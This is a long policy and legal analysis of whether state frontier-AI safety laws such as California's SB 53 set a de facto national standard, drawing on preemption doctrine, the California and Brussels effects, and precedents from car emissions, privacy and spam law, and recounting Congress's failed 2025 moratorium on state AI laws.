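# Whether State AI Safety Laws Become a National Standard When Congress Does Not Act

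## How one state's law can set practice nationwide

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, but three states have passed their own. California was first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, Illinois in July 2026. The three laws are similar. They apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), identifies their common ground as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk and tell the state about serious incidents.

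Few companies build the AI models these laws cover, and they sell them all over the country. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at five to eight. It concludes that the law "effectively establishes a national compliance standard", because a company is unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Opponents of state regulation had already feared this. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who heads a firm's AI practice group, warned in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that California's rules "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". Both describe a de facto national standard, a rule that is binding in only some states but that companies follow everywhere.

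The federal government has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None of these is a statute. Democrats take over the House of Representatives in January 2027. But nobody knows whether President Trump, who has preferred a voluntary accord with the companies, would sign a federal AI law, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

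The industry argues for overriding state laws because they differ, so one company can face many different rules at once, which critics call a patchwork. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, that the real question was "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" If developers already follow one set of safety rules everywhere, the industry's argument is much weaker for frontier models, though it may still hold for chatbots, hiring software and everything else the states regulate.

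### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two kinds. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers the override from the federal law's structure and purpose. The court may decide that federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as the Supreme Court has for nuclear safety. It may also decide that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, for instance because Congress meant to limit how strict the rules could be.

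Federal preemption of state law depends on a federal law. Congress has not passed an AI safety act, so a court cannot find that SB 53 conflicts with one. A president's order can send federal lawyers to court and attach conditions to some federal money, but it does not repeal a state statute. An agency's regulation can override state law only where Congress has given the agency that power. That limit is why the FTC's proposal of July 2026 is disputed. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

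Even when Congress has not acted, a court can strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade too heavily. It does so under the dormant Commerce Clause, a federal doctrine that judges draw from the constitutional clause giving Congress power over that trade.

Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but states should not rely too heavily on this presumption. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. A statute with a narrow preemption clause can also displace more state law than the clause covers, since the Court has found implied preemption of claims outside a statute's express clause.

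Federal laws also differ in how much state law they override. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days, while one state required reports within five and another allowed thirty. Floor preemption would override the thirty-day rule but leave the stricter five-day rule in force. Ceiling preemption would override both, making ten days the deadline everywhere. Congress could also impose a moratorium, which bans states from making or enforcing laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. Without a federal rule, developers would not have to report incidents until the moratorium ended.

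The main dispute now is over which of these to choose. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the leading House bill, called for floor preemption in November 2026. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to a federal provision that would override states for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

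### Why a company would follow a rule it could ignore

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the spread of strict rules from a large state the "California effect." Scholars had earlier worried about states loosening their rules. Companies can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed to relax their corporate law, and Delaware won. Vogel argued that rules about what a company may sell can instead make standards stricter, with California's limits on car emissions as the main example. In *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, Ma and Woods (2022) cite an estimate that Californians spent roughly one of every eight US consumer dollars in 2020. A manufacturer that wants those customers has to meet California's standard, and may then find it cheaper to make one product line than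 two.

This effect has limits. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reviews the research and concludes that strict rules are most likely to spread when the strict market is large relative to the lax one, when its rules are significantly tougher, and when complying costs little compared with the value of access. Rules about a product also spread more easily than rules about how it is made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the example of steel. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a buyer's government has little influence over which furnace is used.

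Statistical tests roughly fit this. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked for California's influence on other states' total spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role". That total includes a great deal of spending on cleaner factories, where Vogel's critics said the effect would fail. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2012) studied developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards and found evidence consistent with the theory.

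Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a later version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), she named five conditions for one jurisdiction's rule to govern a whole market. These conditions also apply to an American state, with some adjustment.

- **Market size.** Companies must lose more by leaving than by complying. US carmakers sold almost nothing in the EU, so a European directive on recycling old vehicles barely touched them, while Japanese and Korean makers adjusted.
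- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs expertise to write and enforce the rule, and penalties that companies care about. For a state judging the safety of frontier AI, this is a serious question.
- **Strict rules.** Only the toughest rule spreads, because a company that meets it has usually met the others.
- **A target that cannot move.** Consumers stay where they live, while capital can go elsewhere. This matters for the Brookings argument, which relies on most large AI companies operating in California. Offices can move to Texas. Californian customers are the firmer hold.
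- **Non-divisibility.** The company must find it impossible or too expensive to follow the strict rule in one place and something else in the others.

The last condition matters most, and Bradford divides it into legal, technical and economic barriers to following different rules in different places. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the barrier was legal. American authorities had cleared the merger, but it ended worldwide because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google faced a technical barrier when it struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe. Often the barrier is just cost. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals rules, wherever it sold the product. By contrast, European labor law stays in Europe because a company can easily give its German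 workers longer vacations than its American workers. Technical barriers can also weaken over time, since a company that dislikes a rule has a strong incentive to find a way to split its product.

The analogy with Brussels has one important limit, because Congress can override California's laws, whereas Bradford found that other governments could do little to restrain the EU.

### One version or two

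Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the strict market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for other markets. The outcome depends on the cost of compliance, the cost of maintaining two versions, and whether customers elsewhere like the compliant version less.

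A stripped-down version of that comparison, with invented figures, shows how it works. Let *C* be the yearly cost of applying a state's rule to all of a company's US business, and let *s* be the state's share of that business. Let *F* be the yearly cost of keeping two versions. Assume that compliance costs rise in proportion to the business they cover. One policy everywhere costs *C*. Two versions cost *sC + F*: compliance in the strict state, plus the expense of the split. One policy is cheaper when *C* is less than *sC + F*, which rearranges to

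(1 − *s*)*C* < *F*.

The left side is the cost of extending the rule to customers who have no legal claim to it. If *C* = $50 million and *s* = 0.2, the extension costs $40 million a year.

| Yearly cost | If *F* = $60 million | If *F* = $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One policy everywhere | $50 million | $50 million |
| Two versions | $10 million + $60 million = $70 million | $10 million + $5 million = $15 million |
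| Cheaper choice | One policy | Two versions |

The company leaves the state only if its profit there, before compliance costs, is less than the cost of the cheaper option, which is $50 million in the first case and $15 million in the second.

*F* depends mostly on how early in production the rule forces a developer to split its product into separate versions, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. The European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI Act would have required training data to be "free of errors and complete". A developer that met such a rule for only some customers would need two sets of data, two trained models and two rounds of testing for every release, so *F* would be very large for a frontier model. If the rule instead required a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, the developer could check where the user is and switch a notice on or off. Siegmann and Anderljung expected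 such rules to spread only weakly, unless customers came to see the notice as a mark of quality.

In Scharpf's steel example, rules about production spread poorly when a company can run a clean furnace for one market and a dirty one for another. A developer that trains one model for the whole country does not divide production this way, so a rule about training could spread further than a rule about the finished product.

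The formula is too simple for paperwork, however. The cost of writing a safety framework hardly depends on how many customers it covers, and anyone in Ohio can read a document that a company posts online for California. Extending a duty to publish therefore costs almost nothing, so companies would probably do it. Incident reports are easier to confine to one state, since a developer can file them in California and send nothing to other states. One statute can therefore set national practice on some of its duties and only in-state practice on others.

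The reasoning also assumes that the strict version is legal everywhere. Bradford expected companies facing rules that are strict in different ways to satisfy all of them, producing a standard tougher than any single government had asked for. But no single version can comply with rules that contradict each other. Schruers gives the example of online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

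### Three routes to a national rule

The cost comparison explains only what companies do voluntarily. Bradford calls this the de facto effect, and it does not change other states' laws.

Legislatures can also copy the text of another state's law, and New York and Illinois did something like this with California's. Copying raises *s*, which can change a company's decision. With *C* still at $50 million and *F* at $35 million, a company with 20 percent of its business in states with the rule would keep separate policies, because extending the rule to the rest would cost $40 million. If copying raised that share to 40 percent, extending the rule would cost $30 million and the company would adopt one policy.

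Finally, Congress can adopt a state's rule as federal law. Companies often help out of self-interest. Vogel and Kagan describe firms with plants in strict states that joined environmentalists in pressing for federal pollution rules, because the rules would burden their competitors elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European-style AI rules might be most likely to enter federal law in a similar way, with states passing them first and companies then lobbying Congress. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each of the three frontier laws lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

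State officials may resist this less than the preemption fight suggests. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported in November 2026 that the National Governors Association, in a bipartisan position, wants Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope and the states to keep the areas they already govern. Fiefia would likewise leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which the frontier laws address, to the federal government.

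### What to ask of each case

A claim that a state has set a national standard can fail at several points, so three questions apply to each of the cases.

Showing that a state's law changed practice outside the state requires evidence of what a company did elsewhere before and after the law, for each duty the law imposes. A company's headquarters being in California doesn't show how it treats a customer in Georgia.

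**Did the law cause the change?** Brookings analysts called SB 53 a national standard, but they also wrote that much of it codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. European rules reach many of the same developers. Bradford's theory suggests that companies subject to a California or Brussels effect would often have preferred a different rule and adjusted because losing the market was worse. A company that supported the bill and already did what it requires is weaker evidence of such an effect.

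Congress can preempt a state AI safety law, and a court can strike one down, but neither step forces a company to withdraw a safety framework it has already published. Whether the company keeps its promises would then depend on whether it still has a reason to, since no state could punish it for breaking them.

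## Two precedents and a warning: car emissions, privacy and spam email

Vogel based his theory of the California effect on the state's car emissions limits, which have shaped cars sold nationwide for decades. But California needs federal permission to set those limits, and the federal government has been withdrawing it since 2025. The state's privacy law needed no permission, and it has spread less evenly. The main rule in its spam email law, a ban on sending marketing email without the recipient's consent, never took effect because Congress passed a weaker law first.

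### The Clean Air Act waiver

California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, passing its first law in 1959 and writing the country's first vehicle emission standards during the 1960s. Congress passed its own statute in 1965, which did not mention preemption. As more states became active, manufacturers faced what a federal appeals court later called "an anarchic patchwork of federal and state regulatory programs", and in 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own standards for new vehicles. California's delegation negotiated an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The state can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for a particular set of rules. The exception was open to any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, but only California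 had.

The law gives EPA little room to refuse a waiver. California must conclude that its standards, taken as a whole, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds that this conclusion is arbitrary, that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the section of the act on federal vehicle standards, which takes account of feasibility, cost and lead time. California has received more than 100 waivers since 1967. Before 2025, EPA had denied only one request, in 2008, and withdrawn only one waiver, in 2019, both concerning greenhouse gases.

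In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's emissions standards. These states don't need their own waiver, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), but they must copy the standards exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Manufacturers therefore never have to design for more than two sets of rules. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* describes this as a choice between building "federal cars" and "California cars".

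By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The state's air regulator estimates that they and California account for 39.7 percent of new registrations for cars and light trucks and 25.4 percent for heavy vehicles. Individual rules reach fewer buyers; for example, Reuters' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle* (2026) puts California and the 11 states that adopted its electric-vehicle requirement at 29 percent of US sales.

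### How the carmakers responded

California's Low-Emission Vehicle program, adopted in 1990, limited each manufacturer's average emissions and tightened the limit every year. For passenger cars, the limit on one group of smog-forming gases fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. A manufacturer could still sell dirtier models if it sold enough clean ones. The program also required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of each large manufacturer's California sales in 1998 and 10 percent in 2003.

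The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) describes other states' efforts to adopt the same rules. Thirteen northeastern states pledged in 1991 to adopt them, and by 1993 Massachusetts, New York and Maine had done so. That fall the manufacturers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in every state except California if the northeastern states gave up the California program, and the quota in particular. Negotiations took more than four years. Under the resulting National Low Emission Vehicle program, the cleaner cars would reach the Northeast in 1999 and the rest of the country in 2001. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join, partly because they wanted to keep the quota.

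The council concluded that the manufacturers would have had no incentive to agree without the technology that California's program had produced and the other states' right to adopt that program. The timing supports this, because the Clean Air Act put off the next round of federal standards until the 2004 model year, so EPA could not have required cleaner cars on the same schedule. The agreement is good evidence that a state's rule changed what companies sold in states that had not adopted it.

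Only part of California's program spread, however. Manufacturers could put a better catalyst in every car and avoid the expense of designing two versions. But they could meet a sales quota by sending enough electric cars to just the states that had one. They were willing to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide largely to keep the quota from spreading. The quota then failed even in California, which weakened it repeatedly. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion on zero-emission vehicles that, by 2006, looked unlikely to sell widely.

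The federal government also copied California directly. The first federal emission standards came largely from the state, and in 1990 Congress required on-board diagnostic devices, which detect faults in a car's emission controls, two years after California did. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that many companies have been willing to build all their vehicles to California's standards even when those are stricter than the federal ones.

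### The waiver's withdrawal and return

In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the parts of California's 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission vehicles, a policy it called "One National Program". Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had already agreed with California on a voluntary framework, which the California Air Resources Board offered as "an alternative path forward" for the whole country in *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. Volvo joined later. According to the board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*, the companies promised to cut their vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions every year through model year 2026, at about the rate the Obama administration had required. Chiotakis (2020) reported for the radio station KCRW that the commitment applied nationwide.

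These companies accepted nationwide limits that no government could then impose on them. Their motives were mixed. A federal appeals court later noted that they had already invested in updating their fleets and that demand for electric vehicles was growing. California's rules had presumably prompted some of the investment, but the demand was a separate reason to continue. The companies may also have expected a Democratic president to restore the waiver, as EPA did in March 2022. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead backed the Trump administration in court.

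### Congress cancels three waivers

The second Trump administration chose a method that was harder to reverse. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a federal agency's new rule with a resolution that senators cannot filibuster, so a simple majority is enough. Once the president signs it, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law authorizing one. In February 2025 EPA announced that it would send Congress three of California's waivers as "rules". One let the state require all new cars to be zero-emission by 2035, and the others covered trucks and heavy engines.

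EPA had held for decades that a waiver is an order about one state, not a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, and the Senate parliamentarian both agreed with that older view. Senate Republicans used a procedural ruling to get around both and narrowly passed the three resolutions. Trump signed them on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

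That lawsuit has not settled the matter. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). A dispute over which trade groups could join the case was still going on in July, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

California has told manufacturers that they may choose whether to follow the canceled standards but could face penalties later if the state wins. Reuters found in February 2026 that many were complying, although California had said it would not enforce that year's electric-vehicle target. They are probably acting more from fear of those penalties than from enthusiasm, since manufacturers have written off $55 billion of investment in electric vehicles since Trump's election.

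In June 2026 EPA targeted the older standards that California had fallen back on by sending Congress four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the move (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026) and ordered EPA to restore the waivers to their earlier status. The administration appealed two weeks later (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026). On November 4 Senate Republican leaders asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling (Reuters, *Senate Republicans ask court to overturn ruling on EPA California vehicle emissions*, 2026).

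The older standards are still in force for now. Grist calls them the country's most important government policy on vehicle emissions, because the federal government has dropped nearly all its own limits on carbon pollution from cars.

Howell's order restrains EPA but not Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026), she acknowledged that a court cannot stop Congress from voting. In September the House voted to cancel two other California waivers, one for ships in port and one for smaller harbor vessels. The Senate voted to cancel the ship waiver on December 3, according to LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026), and the harbor waiver a few hours later. Both resolutions await Trump's signature.

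A separate federal lawsuit could do more damage. Grist reports that the administration is challenging California's authority to set any limits on greenhouse gases from cars, arguing that such limits amount to regulating fuel economy. Federal judges have sided with California on this before, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

California's influence over cars therefore rested on federal permission. In 1967, Congress took the power to set emission standards away from the states and gave it back only to California. No federal statute has taken away the states' power over AI safety, so SB 53 has no waiver to cancel with a fast-track resolution, and EPA's tactic would not work against it. Overriding the law would take an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

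Federal law lets other states adopt California's car emissions standards only if they copy them exactly, so manufacturers face no more than two sets of rules. No similar rule stopped New York and Illinois from adding to California's frontier AI law.

### Privacy: uneven spread without a waiver

Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, so California was free to write its own. Governor Jerry Brown signed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It gave residents the right to find out what personal information a company had collected about them, have it deleted, and tell the company not to sell it. It applied to businesses with more than $25 million in annual revenue and to smaller ones that dealt heavily in personal data. In November 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that added a right to correct mistakes and created a state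 agency to enforce the law.

These rights belong only to California residents, but some companies extended them. In November 2019 Julie Brill, then Microsoft's chief privacy officer, announced that the company would honor the law's core rights for all its customers in the United States. Mozilla let Firefox users everywhere ask it to delete the usage data their browsers had sent it.

Facebook took a narrower approach. In July 2020 it introduced a setting called Limited Data Use, which restricted how it processed information that businesses sent it about people in California. Google gave websites that used its advertising tools a similar option to restrict data use only for Californian visitors.

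The difference makes sense given how these companies earn money. Microsoft sells mostly software and cloud services, so once it had built the tools for Californians, it lost little by opening them to everyone. A company that depends on targeted advertising can lose revenue whenever someone opts out. It can also easily treat Californians differently, because it can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address.

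Websites subject to the law generally have to offer a link for opting out of the sale of personal information. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tracked this link automatically over time and from several states. Some websites showed it early and in every state examined. But even after the law took effect, a significant number of websites subject to it offered no way to opt out. A link shown in another state is weak evidence that a company will honor requests from there, since the company can still ask for proof of California residence.

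Californians have had trouble using the right too. In 2020 Consumer Reports asked more than 500 of them to try opting out with companies on the state's register of data brokers, which are firms that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Three volunteers tested each company. On 42.5 percent of the websites, at least one of the three could not find the opt-out link, and on 12.6 percent none could. The right is unlikely to set the standard elsewhere if companies implement it this poorly in California.

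Other states passed privacy laws, but most did not copy California's. Virginia enacted a more business-friendly version in 2021, drawing on a bill that had failed in Washington State. It let residents see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. However, only the state attorney general could enforce the law, and companies had 30 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. It also left out data about employees, which California's law covers. By the end of 2024, 18 states besides California had general privacy laws, and most followed Virginia's basic design. California had persuaded other legislatures that they needed a privacy law, but Virginia's gave industry a milder version to recommend.

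Congress tried twice to replace these laws with a federal one. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 to 2 in July 2022. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, including most of California's, and both votes against it came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never brought it to a floor vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, objected that the bill's enforcement was too weak.

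Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their draft would also have overridden most state privacy laws, and California's privacy agency opposed it. The bill also faced objections unrelated to preemption. House Republican leaders disliked that it let individuals sue companies, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after a revision removed protections against discrimination. The House committee canceled its vote on the bill in June, minutes before the meeting was due to start.

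### Spam: a strict state law and a weaker federal one

In September 2003 Governor Gray Davis signed a California law that banned marketers from sending commercial email from the state or to a Californian address without the recipient's prior consent. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law was due to start. It let companies send unsolicited commercial email until the recipient asked them to stop, if the messages were not deceptive and included a way to opt out. It left enforcement to federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers, so ordinary recipients could not sue under it. It overrode state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except for their bans on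 false or deceptive messages. That exception preserved part of California's law but not its consent requirement.

Email addresses rarely reveal where their owners live, so a company that could not identify Californians would have had to get consent from everyone to comply with California's law. That might have made the law a national standard, but it also gave marketers a reason to lobby Congress for a federal statute that would quickly override the state law.

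### The three questions

Cars provide the best evidence that California's rules changed practice in other states, since manufacturers agreed to sell cleaner vehicles in states that had never adopted those rules. Privacy practices vary by company, and even a company that gave people outside California the right to delete their data might not have given them the right to stop its sale. California's consent rule for email had no chance to change practice anywhere.

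It is harder to show that the state law was the cause. In the 1990s the manufacturers stated in their offer that they wanted other states to give up the California program, which is direct evidence. The agreements of 2019 and 2020 are less clear, because the companies had commercial reasons to continue. Microsoft is also a doubtful example, because in May 2018, before California had passed its privacy law, the company said it would extend the main rights in the European Union's new data protection law to consumers worldwide. California's law may have added little to that policy. California's spam law cannot have been the only cause of the federal one, since senators had introduced the CAN-SPAM bill in April 2003, five months before Davis signed the state law. More likely, it led Congress to act sooner.

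Congress can override state rules in all three areas. It overrode California's consent rule for spam with an ordinary statute, and it has canceled some of the car emissions waivers by simple majority. California's privacy law has survived so far because Congress could not agree on a replacement, and in 2022 because a Californian controlled the House's agenda. SB 53 is in the same legal position as the privacy law, so Congress could override it with an ordinary statute too.

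## Congress's failed attempts to block state AI laws in 2025

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, each time by adding a ban to a large bill that they expected to pass for other reasons. The first attempt began in May, four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It proposed a moratorium on state laws with no federal rule to replace them, whereas the CAN-SPAM Act had replaced California's spam law with a weaker federal one.

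### Ten years in the House budget bill

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the moratorium on May 11, 2025, in a part of the budget bill about modernizing federal computer systems. The key clause, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10 Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing their own rules on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

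Guthrie argued that the country needed to resolve a patchwork of state rules. His committee rejected an amendment to remove the moratorium and approved the bill by 30 to 24 on party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). About forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that week to protest. They objected most to the lack of any replacement, which they said would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI," StateScoop reported.

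House Republicans then limited the moratorium to laws restricting AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The first change probably mattered little, since companies sell nearly all commercial AI across state lines. The second would have spared many state laws against sexual deepfakes, but not SB 53, whose penalties are civil.

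On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill also contained most of President Trump's tax and immigration agenda. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill but later said she was "100 percent opposed" to the AI provision.

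### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans were passing the budget through reconciliation, a procedure that protects a bill from a Senate filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A flat ban on state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so the House text would probably have broken the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

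Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the proposed moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on federal money. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. States that wanted money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version on June 21. Her ruling meant the moratorium needed a simple majority instead of 60 votes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

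Senators then argued over how much money a state would lose by refusing the AI conditions. Cruz said it would lose only its share of the new $500 million. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text reached the whole program, because federal officials could take back money they had already committed to the states and attach the conditions when they committed it again. Under that reading, adding 1.2 percent to the fund would bind every state that used the fund. Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely agree with Cantwell's reading.

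The parliamentarian reopened her review and by June 27 had ruled that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). If Cruz had fully complied, the moratorium would have been much weaker, since a state could have kept its laws by giving up a share of a fairly small grant, as California might well have done. Arnold and Bullock still considered the problem unfixed on June 30, the day before the vote.

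### Who wanted it and who didn't

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation." Startup groups similarly argued that small companies could not afford to follow many regimes at once. In a statement that Cruz circulated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended the pause as a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

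The opposition included much of Cruz's own party. On June 27, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill but warned that this part "threatens to undo all the work states have done" against misuse of AI (Republican governors, 2025). These governors had their own states' laws to protect. *The State of State AI*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that Republican legislators had introduced nearly 41 percent of the AI bills that became law in 2025 (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). Before California finished its session, the share was close to 75 percent.

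Several Republican senators shared this concern, and some also disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Child-safety groups and bereaved parents objected too. Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability." Opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

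### A short compromise and a 99 to 1 vote

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. But critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce an exempt law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). On June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) working on child safety and consumer protection wrote to the Senate opposing the new text.

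Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. She said in a statement to MeriTalk, reported in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted against it.

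Hung (2026), in a law-journal article on the provision, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the moratorium. It was, but the fight was closer than the count suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier.

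The contest was probably close. The Senate had 53 Republicans, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them. Broadband Breakfast had listed three doubters in June: Blackburn, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the final amendment, was a fourth. Once there was a majority against the moratorium, other Republicans had little to gain by defending it. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium.

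### The defense bill

Guthrie promised to keep trying. In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, either through the defense bill or by executive order. Cruz had claimed that Trump approved of the June compromise with Blackburn, but this time Trump publicly asked Congress to act.

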